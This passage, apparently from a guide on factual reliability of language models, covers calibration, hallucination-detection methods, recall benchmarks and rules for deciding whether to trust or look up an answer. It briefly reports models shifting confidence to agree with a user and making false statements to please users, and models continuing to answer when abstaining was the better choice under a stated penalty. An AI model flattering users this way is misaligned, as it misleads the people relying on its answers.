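A model's confidence tends to be better calibrated before it is trained as a chatbot. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found that models with only their initial training, answering without reasoning first, are usually well calibrated on whole answers as well as single tokens. If such a model names Florence in eight of ten attempts, Florence has roughly an 80% chance of being correct.

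Later training can break this link. Reinforcement learning rewards good answers but doesn't usually reward accurate probabilities, so the model may learn to give the same answer nearly every time. An answer that appears eight times out of ten may then have much less than an 80% chance of being right. In the same study, one version of Mistral 7B, a small open model, remained fairly well calibrated after it was trained to imitate example answers, but a version trained further on which of two answers people preferred was much less well calibrated.

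The evidence on imitation training alone is less clear. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) found that models trained to follow instructions were more overconfident than the original models in every language tested. Many such models have had several kinds of later training, so it is hard to tell which kind made them more overconfident.

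Kadavath and colleagues found that a model trained on human feedback looked badly calibrated, but that dividing its raw scores by 2.5 before converting them to probabilities largely fixed this on three tests. This adjustment, called raising the temperature, moves probability from the top-ranked answer to the others without changing the order of the answers. The researchers warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might cause distortions that this can't fix.

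Chat models also tend to favour answers that appear to be their own. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that models were more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own earlier reply than when the same answer appeared in the user's message. It may therefore help to ask about an answer in a new conversation, with a neutral prompt such as "A proposed answer is Florence. How likely is it to be correct?" If the user instead writes "I'm sure it's Florence", the model may adjust its confidence to agree, a tendency noted in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026).

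### Asking about a recalled source

When a model names a book, paper or court case, asking about its details can reveal more than asking whether it exists. Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) compared the two approaches in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* They asked directly whether a title was real, ten times for each wording. They also asked indirectly, by asking who had written it three times in separate conversations. A model then estimated how much the author lists overlapped, from 0% to 100%.

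When asked whether a paper titled "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey" existed, the model answered yes. When asked who wrote it, the model named Ran Gelles, Ankur Moitra and Amit Sahai in some attempts, and Anup Rao and Amir Yehudayoff in another. The idea of comparing details across attempts comes from police interviews, where witnesses questioned separately are more likely to give the same "yes" than to invent the same details.

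The researchers had GPT-3, ChatGPT, GPT-4 and three Llama 2 models each produce 1,000 titles on computer science topics, then searched the web for exact matches. Four experts checked a sample of 100 and agreed with the search at least 99% of the time. The models often gave accurate authors for real titles but inconsistent authors for invented ones. Inconsistent answers are a reason to look up the source, but they don't prove it is invented, because a model may recall a real title without recalling its authors.

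The method also suits other subjects with fixed details, such as court cases and people. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a lawyer asked ChatGPT directly whether the invented Varghese case was real. Asking for the judge and the facts of the case in each of three new conversations might have revealed that it was invented. For an obscure engineer, the question could be about an employer or a project.

### Comparing a direct answer with a step-by-step one

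If a question depends on several facts, the user can also ask for them one at a time. Madhwal and colleagues had nine models answer 1,433 such questions directly, then again with each question broken into steps. They treated the direct answer as unreliable if the two final answers disagreed.

When asked directly when work began on the world's second longest road tunnel, GPT-5.1 answered 2002. When asked to answer step by step, it named the Yamate Tunnel in Tokyo and then gave 1992, the expected answer. But when GPT-5.1's two answers to a question disagreed, both were wrong 67% of the time, only the direct answer was right 18% of the time, and only the step-by-step answer was right 15% of the time. Disagreement is therefore a reason to look the answer up rather than switch to the other one.

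The table compares this method with two cheaper checks. The AUROC figures are averages over the six tests for GPT-5.1, and the costs are averages over all the models.

| Check | Model calls | Tokens, relative to one direct answer | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permit "I don't know", with 15 worked examples | 1 | 1.2 times | 0.63 |
| Ask "Are you sure?" after the answer | 2 | 1.3 times | 0.67 |
| Compare direct and step-by-step answers | 4 | 5.6 times | 0.73 |

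Each of these checks only accepts or flags an answer, which tends to give a lower AUROC than a score with many levels. The two checks also catch different errors. On one test where GPT-5.1 often gave the same wrong answer both ways, "Are you sure?" did better than the comparison. Flagging an answer when either check failed raised the average AUROC to 0.76.

For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the comparison did no better than strict repetition, with an AUROC of 0.73 against 0.76, but it did do better for three open models. The researchers had also checked every breakdown by hand, a check that an ordinary user wouldn't have. A question about one fact, such as Conti's birthplace, can't be broken up like this. The nearest equivalent is to ask for a short biography in a new conversation and see whether it gives the same city, although the study didn't test that.

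### Token probabilities and internal states

Some services let developers see the probability of each token in an answer. A common score averages −ln p over the tokens, where p is each token's probability. Another uses only the least likely token, which makes sense when one year is the only uncertain part of a long sentence. Either score requires just one answer and almost no extra computation.

These probabilities mix uncertainty about the fact with uncertainty about the wording. A model may give nearly all its probability to answers that name Florence, but split it between "Florence" and "He was born in Florence". Even before chatbots became common, Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020) found in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* that the token probabilities of three early models were poorly calibrated on questions. If a service doesn't show its model's probabilities, another model's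 are a poor substitute. When Manakul and colleagues used LLaMA's probabilities to judge passages by GPT-3, the best correlation with human ratings was only 0.36.

Researchers with access to a model's weights can train a probe, the kind of classifier that revealed hidden knowledge in *Inside-Out*. Training requires a set of questions with known answers, but scoring a new answer afterward takes very little compute. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes a probe that predicts semantic entropy instead of correctness, so it can be trained without known answers and, once trained, doesn't need repeated sampling.

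A probe trained on one subject may not work on another. Kadavath and colleagues tested this with P(IK), which also relies on a classifier attached to the model. The table shows the AUROC of P(IK) for their largest model. The broader training covered the first four tasks but not the last.

| Tested on | Trained on trivia only | Broader training |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
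| Completing stories | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Writing short programs | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| School mathematics problems | 0.62 | 0.75 |

Even where the trivia classifier separated the questions fairly well, its percentages were often badly calibrated on the new tasks, usually too low.

Later studies have reached different conclusions about how far probes transfer, partly because they test different kinds of transfer. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes generally failed on new tasks, but that a probe trained on any one of TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA worked on the other two. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025), a different kind of probe transferred well between statements about cities, medicines and word definitions. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes trained on simple factual statements did better on a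 broad multiple-choice exam than probes trained on that exam.

Probes fail worst outside ordinary recall. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model transferred well among five types of truth but failed to detect false statements made to please the user.

A probe trained on one set of short factual questions will therefore probably work on another, but none of these studies tested whether a probe trained on famous people works on obscure ones. Such a probe could learn to rely on whether the model recognises a name, since models have internal features for that. It would then give the wrong result for someone like Josef Kittler, because GPT-4 recognised his name but got his university wrong.

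### False answers that repeat every time

All of these methods have trouble when a model gives the same false answer every time. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) collected a main answer and 15 further samples for each question, and called it a self-consistent error if all 16 were wrong and had the same meaning. They measured how well each method distinguished correct answers from these errors and from errors that varied between attempts. The table shows the AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA.

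| Method | Errors that varied | Errors that repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| P(True) | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.92 | 0.52 |
| Probe trained on science questions | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| Probe trained on TriviaQA | 0.93 | 0.79 |

The result for semantic entropy follows almost directly from the definition, because the researchers selected errors on which every sample agreed. These errors have an entropy of zero, so no correct answer could look more certain. The drops for the other methods are more informative because they show that the model's internal numbers also contain weaker signs of these errors than of others.

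A model will keep repeating a wrong answer only if it assigns it a high probability. If the most likely answer has a probability of 50%, the model will give it ten times in a row about 0.1% of the time. This rises to 35% of the time if the answer's probability is 90%, and 60% if it is 95%. A model that is guessing evenly among 365 birthdays will almost never give the same one ten times, so agreement on a full date of birth is fairly good evidence that it has stored something.

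A model can give the same false answer most of the time for several reasons. The training text may repeat a common misconception or link the person strongly with the wrong thing, as with Kittler and the University of Surrey. A French-sounding name may suggest the same wrong nationality every time. Later training can also turn a mild preference into a near certainty. Tan and colleagues suggested misconceptions in the training text and biases from later training as possible causes, but left the question open.

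It is unknown how often models repeat the same wrong answer about obscure facts. Tan and colleagues did not divide their questions by popularity, but they did compare models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. Repeated errors therefore make up a larger share of the larger models' mistakes. Among obscure facts, they are probably more common for nationalities and professions, where one guess is often much more likely than the others, than for exact dates.

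A second model can help, because different models tend to repeat different errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues gave one model's answers to another and also trained a probe on the second model's internal numbers. For the repeated errors in the table, this raised the AUROC of the probe trained on TriviaQA from 0.79 to 0.85. A user can simply ask a model from a different company, but the two models will still agree if both have learned the same misconception.

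### Whether thinking hides signs of doubt

When a model thinks before answering, the token probability of its final answer can overstate its confidence. If it weighs up Rome and Florence and then writes "so it must be Florence", the probability of "Florence" in the final answer will be close to 100%, however uncertain the earlier choice was.

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2025) found that prompting for step-by-step reasoning reduced hallucinations but made the remaining ones harder to detect with several common methods. This happened in both ordinary chat models and models trained to think. So thinking can improve the answers while making a confidence score less useful for choosing among them.

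A model's thinking may show uncertainty that its final answer doesn't. *When Thinking Hurts* (2026) studied models that answer questions about images. The uncertainty of the tokens in their thinking predicted hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.786, and the length of the thinking predicted them almost as well. The uncertainty of the final answer predicted them worse than chance. Questions about images differ from factual recall, but phrases such as "Hmm, not sure" also appeared in Qwen3-8B's thinking when it dropped correct trivia answers.

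Stated confidence doesn't seem to get worse in the same way. In ConfidenceBench, GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 with low thinking to 0.117 with standard thinking, and was 0.121 with high thinking. Some of that improvement may come from better answers.

Repeating the question is still useful if the model reasons from scratch each time, because a close choice can then go either way. If the service shows the reasoning, comparing it across attempts is useful too. *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection* (2025) describes a case in which most attempts reached the same answer, New York City, through very different reasoning that often included unsupported claims. If ten attempts all name Florence but give conflicting accounts of Conti's early life, their agreement is weaker evidence than ten matching answers would otherwise be.

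## Reading benchmark scores for factual recall

Developers and testing companies publish factual recall scores that users can compare before choosing a model. The scores come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Many score tables leave out precision, but readers can often calculate it from the other figures. The term "hallucination rate" means different things in different tables.

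### SimpleQA and its scoring

OpenAI released SimpleQA in 2024, when the leading models had become too good at TriviaQA and Natural Questions for those tests to distinguish between them. It has 4,326 questions written by people, each with a single answer that shouldn't change over time (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024, *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*). One asks who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. Writers could keep a question only if at least one of four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, got it wrong. A second person then answered each remaining question independently, and the researchers kept it only if the two answers matched and the sources came from at least two websites.

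A grading model marks each answer correct, incorrect or not attempted. To get a single number, Wei and colleagues combined the share of all questions answered correctly with precision:

F-score = 2 × correct × precision ÷ (correct + precision)

Very different models can get nearly the same F-score. A model that answers every question and gets 30% right has an F-score of 30%. A model that answers less than a quarter of the questions, but with a precision of 80%, gets 19% of all the questions right and also has an F-score of about 30%. The second model is far more useful to someone who can look up the rest.

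The F-score also rewards guessing. The formula simplifies to 2 × correct ÷ (1 + attempted), so a guess raises the expected score whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current F-score. A model with an F-score of 40% gains from any guess with a better than 20% chance. Wei and colleagues acknowledged this problem and suggested subtracting a penalty for each wrong answer instead. With a penalty of nine points, a model scores above zero only if its precision is over 90%. The best model they tested, o1-preview, had a precision of 47%.

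### A cleaner version

SimpleQA had some odd features, including 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cut it to 1,000 questions. They removed near-duplicates, balanced the topics, and corrected or dropped questions with wrong or disputed answers. They also removed questions whose source websites restrict the use of their text for AI.

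The new version accepts a range of answers to many numerical questions. If the expected length of a cycle race is 105 km, any answer from 103 to 107 km is correct. This change alone raised the F-score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 56.5% to 58.4%. The next change, dropping the questions that three leading models had all answered correctly, lowered it to 55.6%. A difference of two or three points between versions of a test may therefore have nothing to do with the model.

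Gemini 2.5 Pro still came first. Claude Opus 4 came seventh, with an F-score of 28.3%, but its precision was 54.1%, almost the same as Gemini's 55.9%. It ranked so low because it declined about two thirds of the questions.

The choice of questions may also have put some models at a disadvantage. When several questions were similar, Haas and colleagues preferred ones that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all got wrong. GPT-4o and two newer Claude models scored about four points lower on the resulting benchmark than on the original SimpleQA, while most other models' scores changed little.

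### FACTS Parametric

Google's FACTS Parametric, described by Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, has 2,104 questions based on what many users want to know, such as the home town of the musician Kevin Abstract. Every answer appears in Wikipedia. The researchers kept only questions that five open models had all failed to answer. They left commercial models out of this step to avoid favouring or penalising any of the models they planned to compare. Three people then checked each question and answer.

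The table shows results for five models on both of Google's tests. The results date from September and December 2025, and newer models have since replaced all five.

| Model | SimpleQA Verified: correct | SimpleQA Verified: precision | FACTS Parametric: correct | FACTS Parametric: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3% | 55.9% | 63.2% | 64.5% |
| GPT-5 | 50.9% | 53.8% | 55.7% | 64.3% |
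| o3 | 51.6% | 52.0% | 57.0% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 17.3% | 42.8% | 16.0% | 49.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.5% | 36.9% | 20.3% | 37.2% |

On both tests, o3 gave slightly more correct answers than GPT-5, but GPT-5's answers were more reliable because it declined more often. The newer Gemini 3 Pro led FACTS Parametric with 76.4% correct and a precision of 77.6%.

Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* raises the objection that Google created the benchmark and its own model came first. Gemini 2.5 Pro also drafted the answers and graded the responses. Cheng and colleagues found that a panel of graders from three companies produced the same ranking, and they keep half the questions private. Still, on AA-Omniscience, an outside test, Grok 4 and GPT-5 both answered more questions correctly than Gemini 2.5 Pro. That test covers different subjects, so the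 result doesn't prove that Google's tests are biased, but it is a good reason to check more than one test.

### What AA-Omniscience measures

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, released the AA-Omniscience benchmark in November 2025 (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software, science and the humanities. A program based on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and filtered out easy or ambiguous ones. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, and another asks which county a farm in a 1963 Arkansas court case was in.

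Models answer without search, and the prompt tells them that it is better to admit not knowing than to give a wrong answer. A grading model then sorts the responses into four groups. For coal coke, the expected answer is 24.8 million Btu per short ton, so "25" is partly correct and "28.0" is incorrect. If c, p, i and a are the numbers of correct, partly correct, incorrect and unattempted responses, the main scores are:

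accuracy = c ÷ (c + p + i + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i) ÷ (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i ÷ (p + i + a)

The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't answer correctly. It is easy to misread because it leaves out the correct answers. Precision is the number of correct answers divided by the total number of correct and wrong answers.

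In November 2025, Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest hallucination rate of the 36 models tested, 26%, but it answered only 16% of questions correctly. It gave wrong answers to 26% of the other 84%, or about 22% of all questions, so more than half of the answers it gave were false.

At that time, only three models had net scores above zero: Claude Opus 4.1 (4.8), GPT-5.1 and Grok 4. A model that refused every question would have scored zero and ranked fourth. In *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the article that announced the test, Artificial Analysis noted that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer a difficult question correctly.

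### Calculating precision from the current scores

Models have improved a lot since then. The current version of Artificial Analysis' benchmark, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, leaves out questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Even so, the best net score in November 2026 was 54, for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at its high thinking setting. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 46, both at their maximum settings. These scores don't include the newer Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

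Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%. Its net score was 46, so it must have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly (68 − 46). Its precision was therefore 68 ÷ (68 + 22), or about 76%.

For Carbon, the calculation starts from the net score of 54 and the hallucination rate of 11%. If c is the percentage correct, the percentage wrong is 0.11 × (100 − c), so:

c − 0.11 × (100 − c) = 54

This gives c = 65 ÷ 1.11, or about 59% correct. About 5% were wrong, and precision was about 93%.

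The next table shows these results alongside three from the original test. The figures for wrong answers and precision are calculated from the published scores, as are GPT-5's and Haiku 4.5's net scores, Fable 5.1's hallucination rate and Carbon's accuracy. The two versions of the test have different questions, so only models tested on the same version are directly comparable.

| Model | Version | Correct | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score | Precision |
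|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Original | 36% | 31% | 48% | 4.8 | 54% |
| GPT-5 (high) | Original | 39% | 49% | 81% | −10 | 44% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Original | 16% | 22% | 26% | −6 | 42% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | v1.1 | 68% | 22% | 69% | 46 | 76% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | v1.1 | 59% | 5% | 11% | 54 | 93% |

On 1,000 such questions, Fable 5.1 would give about 90 more correct answers than Carbon, but about 175 more wrong ones. Fable is the better choice only if a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a correct one does good. That might be true for someone collecting leads to check, but probably not for someone who will publish the answers. Carbon's score would stay above zero even with a nine-point penalty for each wrong answer.

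News reports can get these figures wrong. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, attributes that rate to Carbon, but Artificial Analysis reports 11% for Carbon and 4% for an earlier Google model, Gemini 4 Argon. Voss may have confused the two. Voss also calls Carbon unreleased, although Google had made it generally available three days earlier, as Franzen (2026) reported in *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now publicly available*.

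A score also applies only to the thinking setting the testers used. A user whose subscription offers a smaller model or less thinking shouldn't expect the same results.

### Choosing by subject

A model's general ranking is a poor guide to its recall. AA-Omniscience is only one of nine tests in Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. In 2025, Jackson and colleagues found that gpt-oss-120b did well on the version of the index used at the time but often invented answers. Llama 3.1 405B, an older model, ranked much higher for recall than for general ability.

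Models also have different strengths. Claude Opus 4.1 had the best net score in law, software and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science. A lawyer should therefore look at the law results before the overall score. Artificial Analysis has published 600 of the questions, but Jackson and colleagues warn that these are too few to compare models within one subject.

Even the ranking of models by precision can reverse between tests. GPT-5 had higher precision than Claude Opus 4.1 on FACTS Parametric (64% vs. 47%) but lower precision on AA-Omniscience (44% vs. 54%). The tests differed in subjects, prompts and possibly thinking settings, and it isn't clear which difference caused the reversal. For a question about a musician's home town, FACTS Parametric is probably the better guide.

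### Longer conversations, with and without search

Web search has made short factual questions much easier for language models. GPT-5 with search answered 95.1% of SimpleQA correctly, close to the highest score possible given the errors in the test. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) therefore built a harder test, *HalluHard*, from 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Another model asks two follow-up questions in each conversation, and the model being tested must cite sources for its claims.

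Except in programming, the hallucination rate is the share of checked claims whose cited source doesn't exist or doesn't support them, so a true statement with an invented citation counts as a hallucination. For programming, it is the share of responses that contain an invented package, function or similar error. Neither rate is comparable with AA-Omniscience's hallucination rate. Each cell below shows the rate without search, then with search.

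| Model | Law | Research papers | Medical guidelines | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with thinking | 33.5% → 35.6% | 75.3% → 52.6% | 74.0% → 48.8% | 32.2% → 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% → 33.0% | 84.0% → 29.6% | 85.6% → 29.2% | 25.7% → 29.0% |

Search helped most with research papers and medical guidelines, but it did not improve GPT-5.2's results on law. It prevented invented sources better than it prevented unsupported claims. On research papers, search cut the share of GPT-5.2's claims with a faulty reference from 28.1% to 6.4%, but the cited source still did not support 51.6% of the claims.

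Outside programming, models made more errors later in the conversation. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first reply reappeared in its later replies. This is another reason to start a new conversation for each factual question.

Fan and colleagues also ran a smaller test with short questions about art and research papers. Some items were invented, and others were real but little known, such as works shown in local galleries and papers with fewer than 50 citations. The models hallucinated more often about the real items than the invented ones, which they were more likely to decline to answer questions about. This fits the evidence from Claude 3.5 Haiku that a partly familiar name can prevent a refusal.

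### Being right every time

Most recall scores count one answer to each question. Jackson and colleagues found that net scores barely changed when they ran their test ten times, but individual answers can change even when the total stays the same. A model that gets half the questions right on one run and a different half right on the next scores the same both times.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures consistency directly. The Google DeepMind test, released in November 2026, has 544 easy prompts in groups of four similar tasks, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The top five models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right. Their scores fell to between 80.5% and 92.4% when a group counted only if the model got all four tasks right on every run. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest score, according to *An AI reliability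 test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026).

Scores on Humanity's First Exam are of little use for choosing a model to recall obscure facts, because the exam tests simple reasoning and perception, and 73% of the wrong answers involved images. The closest equivalent for facts is WikiProfile, which also requires a model to answer several related questions correctly.

### Why a score may not carry over to other questions

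Benchmark designers choose questions that are hard for models, so a 24% error rate on AA-Omniscience doesn't mean a quarter of a model's everyday answers are false. Fan and colleagues note that the GPT-5 models had a hallucination rate of about 1% on LongFact, a test about well-documented topics, even without search. GPT-5 with thinking had a rate of 64.8% on HalluHard. Each figure is correct for its benchmark's questions and scoring rules.

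Developers may also have trained a model on a test's questions, deliberately or by collecting web pages that contain them. This is a particular risk for SimpleQA, because OpenAI published all its questions and answers in 2024. Artificial Analysis keeps most of its questions private. Across 86 models, the average difference between scores on its public and private questions was only 0.2 points, so there is no sign that training on the public questions has inflated the scores.

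Errors in the expected answers matter more as models improve. Wei and colleagues estimated that about 3% of SimpleQA's questions had a problem, such as reliable sources disagreeing about when Richard Nixon retired from the Naval Reserve. If AA-Omniscience had wrong expected answers at the same rate, they could account for about 40% of Carbon's apparent mistakes, but a much smaller share of Fable 5.1's, because it made more mistakes.

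Small differences can also be due to chance. Cheng and colleagues give a margin of error of about two points either way for most scores on FACTS Parametric. On SimpleQA Verified, which has half as many questions, the margin is about three points, so its results can't show whether GPT-5 or o3 recalls more.

None of these tests is a good measure of recall about people with little written record. SimpleQA required sources from two different websites, which excludes an engineer who appears only in one council's reports. FACTS Parametric required a Wikipedia article, and AA-Omniscience mostly covers professional knowledge. The model at the top of the table may therefore not be the best one for questions about such people.

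Someone with many questions of this kind can compare models on facts they have already looked up. With 50 answers from each model, the better model would almost always score higher if the gap were as large as the one between Carbon and Fable 5.1, but with a gap of three points, the worse model could easily score higher.

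## Deciding whether to use a recalled fact or look it up

A benchmark score is an average over thousands of questions, but a user has to decide about one answer at a time. They can use the answer, look the fact up, or leave it out. The best choice depends on how likely the answer is to be right, how much harm a mistake would do, and how much work it would take to check.

### When an answer is good enough to use

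The points system that Mohamadi, Wang and Li used to test models also works for a user's own decisions. A correct answer is worth 1 point, leaving the answer out is worth 0, and a wrong answer costs c points. An answer with a probability p of being correct is then worth p − c(1 − p) points on average, so using it is better than leaving it out when:

p > c ÷ (1 + c)

If a mistake does as much harm as a correct answer does good, a recalled answer is worth using only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. If a mistake does four times as much harm, the threshold rises to 80%, and at 19 times as much, to 95%. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, credits the underlying theory to a 1970 paper by Chow.

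You can also calculate the penalty from the confidence you require. OpenAI suggests choosing the required confidence t first, then telling the model that it loses t ÷ (1 − t) points for a mistake. Its 2025 preprint gives a penalty of 2 for a confidence of 75%, but the formula gives 3, as *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) points out.

So far the only alternative to using the answer is leaving it out. If a look-up always finds the right answer and costs k points in time or money, it is worth 1 − k. Using the recalled answer is better than looking it up only when:

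p > 1 − k ÷ (1 + c)

The last column of the table assumes that a look-up costs a tenth of what a correct answer is worth.

| Cost of a mistake (c) | Better than leaving it out if p is above | Better than a cheap look-up if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 95% |
| 4 | 80% | 98% |
| 19 | 95% | 99.5% |

When looking up a fact takes little effort, even an answer with a 90% chance of being right is worth checking. Recalled answers are more useful when sources are slow to search or a mistake would do little harm. If a look-up would take more effort than the answer is worth, the choice is between using the answer unchecked and leaving it out.

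A user can't rely on the model to apply the rule. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models kept answering when the stated penalty made abstaining the better choice, although their stated confidence hardly changed. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues told Qwen3-14B to answer only above a confidence of 65% or 85%. It answered 79% of TriviaQA questions and got 43% of those wrong, so it would have scored higher by answering no questions. The user therefore has to estimate p and decide outside the conversation.

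### Estimating the chance that an answer is right

The most direct way to estimate p is to test the model on questions with known answers. The test questions should match the real ones in subject, type of fact and obscurity. Someone with a list of 2,000 botanists can pick 100 at random, look them up and use them as the test set. Picking botanists who have Wikipedia articles would be quicker, but it would make the model look more reliable than it is.

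The user then asks the test questions with the same model, prompt and thinking setting as the real questions, and calculates the same confidence score, such as the number of matching answers out of ten. For each cut-off, they work out what fraction of the answers scoring at least that high are correct.

That precision is an average, and answers just above the cut-off are usually less reliable. Suppose 48 of 50 answers with ten matches are right, and 12 of 20 answers with seven matches are right. Accepting both groups gives a precision of 86%, but an answer with seven matches has only about a 60% chance of being right. The precision of test answers with similar scores is a better guide to whether to accept a single answer.

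Terven and colleagues found that probabilities calibrated on one set of questions can be far too high on another. They used 500 TriviaQA questions to convert Qwen3-14B's P(True) scores into probabilities, then accepted only answers with a probability above 65%, so at most 35% should have been wrong. Of the accepted answers, 23% were wrong on new TriviaQA questions and 63% on Natural Questions. A separately trained scoring model lowered these error rates to 16% and 46%, still above 35% on Natural Questions.

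Some of those errors arose because the grading required an exact match with a listed answer. A reviewer, working from labels suggested by ChatGPT, judged that 40 of 62 answers marked wrong were right. Correcting those grades brought the scoring model's result on Natural Questions close to what it would have scored by answering nothing. The reviewed answers weren't a random sample, but anyone grading a test set should accept different wordings of the right answer.

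A small test set can also mislead by chance. A model with a true error rate of 5% will still get 60 answers in a row right about 4.6% of the time, so a perfect score on 60 answers can't rule out an error rate of about 5%. More generally, if a model makes no mistakes in n answers, its error rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 answers without a mistake.

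Only answers that score above the cut-off count towards these totals, so if a third of them do, the user needs about 180 test questions to get 60 usable answers. Trying many cut-offs and keeping the best makes precision look higher than it is, so it is safer to choose the cut-off on half the questions and measure precision on the other half.

The test set also shows how many answers the user will have to give up. If the model gets a share μ of all questions wrong and the user will accept an error rate of α, they must reject at least this share of the answers:

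(μ − α) ÷ (1 − α)

Suppose a model gets 44 out of 100 questions wrong, and the target is for at most 10% of the answers it keeps to be wrong. Even a perfect confidence score, which rejected only wrong answers, would have to reject 38 answers, leaving 56 right and 6 wrong. The five models that Kotte averaged had about this error rate on TriviaQA. They got 80% wrong on Natural Questions, where at least 78% of answers would have to be rejected to meet the same target. Real confidence scores also reject some right answers, so they would have to reject even more in total.

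### Conformal abstention

Conformal abstention is a way of choosing the cut-off that comes with a mathematical guarantee. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, tested it with Google's Gemini Pro. The model answers each of n test questions several times and judges which answers match. The method keeps the answer with the most matches and uses the number of matches as its score. It then picks the lowest cut-off that satisfies:

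(W + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ α

W is the number of test questions with a wrong answer that scores at or above the cut-off, and α is the highest acceptable error rate. With 200 questions and an α of 5%, W can be at most 9, because 10 ÷ 201 is just under 5%.

The guarantee is that, on average, the model will give wrong answers to at most 5% of new questions, counting those it declines in the total. If it gets 9 of 200 test questions wrong, its error rate is 4.5%, which meets the target. But its precision is 91% if it answered 100 of those questions and only 70% if it answered 30. The decision rule depends on precision, so this guarantee isn't enough to decide whether to use an answer.

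The guarantee is also an average over all the test sets the user might have drawn, and an unlucky test set can produce a cut-off that is too low. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues describe stricter versions that limit this risk but need a larger safety margin. To give 95% assurance from 200 questions, the simplest version needs a margin of nearly nine percentage points, which is more than the whole 5% target.

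Limiting the error rate among accepted answers is harder, as *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) explains. Raising the cut-off can never increase the number of wrong answers accepted, but it can increase their share. When Terven and colleagues raised their cut-off on Natural Questions from 65% to 85%, the P(True) method accepted only one answer, which was wrong.

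Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, instead derived a bound on precision from the share of correct answers the method keeps, the share of all answers it keeps and the model's overall accuracy. Their best method averaged 75% precision on six sets of questions, which is too low for someone who needs 80%. The formula also treats accuracy on the test set as the model's true accuracy, so the bound leaves out the uncertainty added by a small test set.

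All of these guarantees assume that the test questions and the new question are exchangeable, which roughly means they are random draws from the same pool. In Kotte's experiments, cut-offs chosen on one set of questions missed their error target in 14 of 16 transfers to a different set. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) also found that accuracy could fall below the target when the test claims came from a different source. Even with a well-matched test set, the guarantee holds only on average across questions, so the model can do better than the target on well-known botanists and much worse on obscure ones.

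Mistakes the model repeats every time still count towards W. If there are too many, no cut-off will meet the target and the method will decline every question.

### Checking an answer against sources

An answer that isn't reliable enough to use may still be worth checking. The first step is to confirm that the person or thing exists and that the source is about the right one, so the search should include a detail the user already knows, such as a profession, place or date.

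The user then splits the answer into single claims. "The Florentine composer Francesco Bartolomeo Conti worked in Vienna" contains three: that he was a composer, that he came from Florence and that he worked in Vienna. Each claim should include the full name, since nobody can check "He worked in Vienna" on its own. The user looks up each claim and records whether the sources confirm it, contradict it or don't mention it. Two websites that copied the same sentence count as one source.

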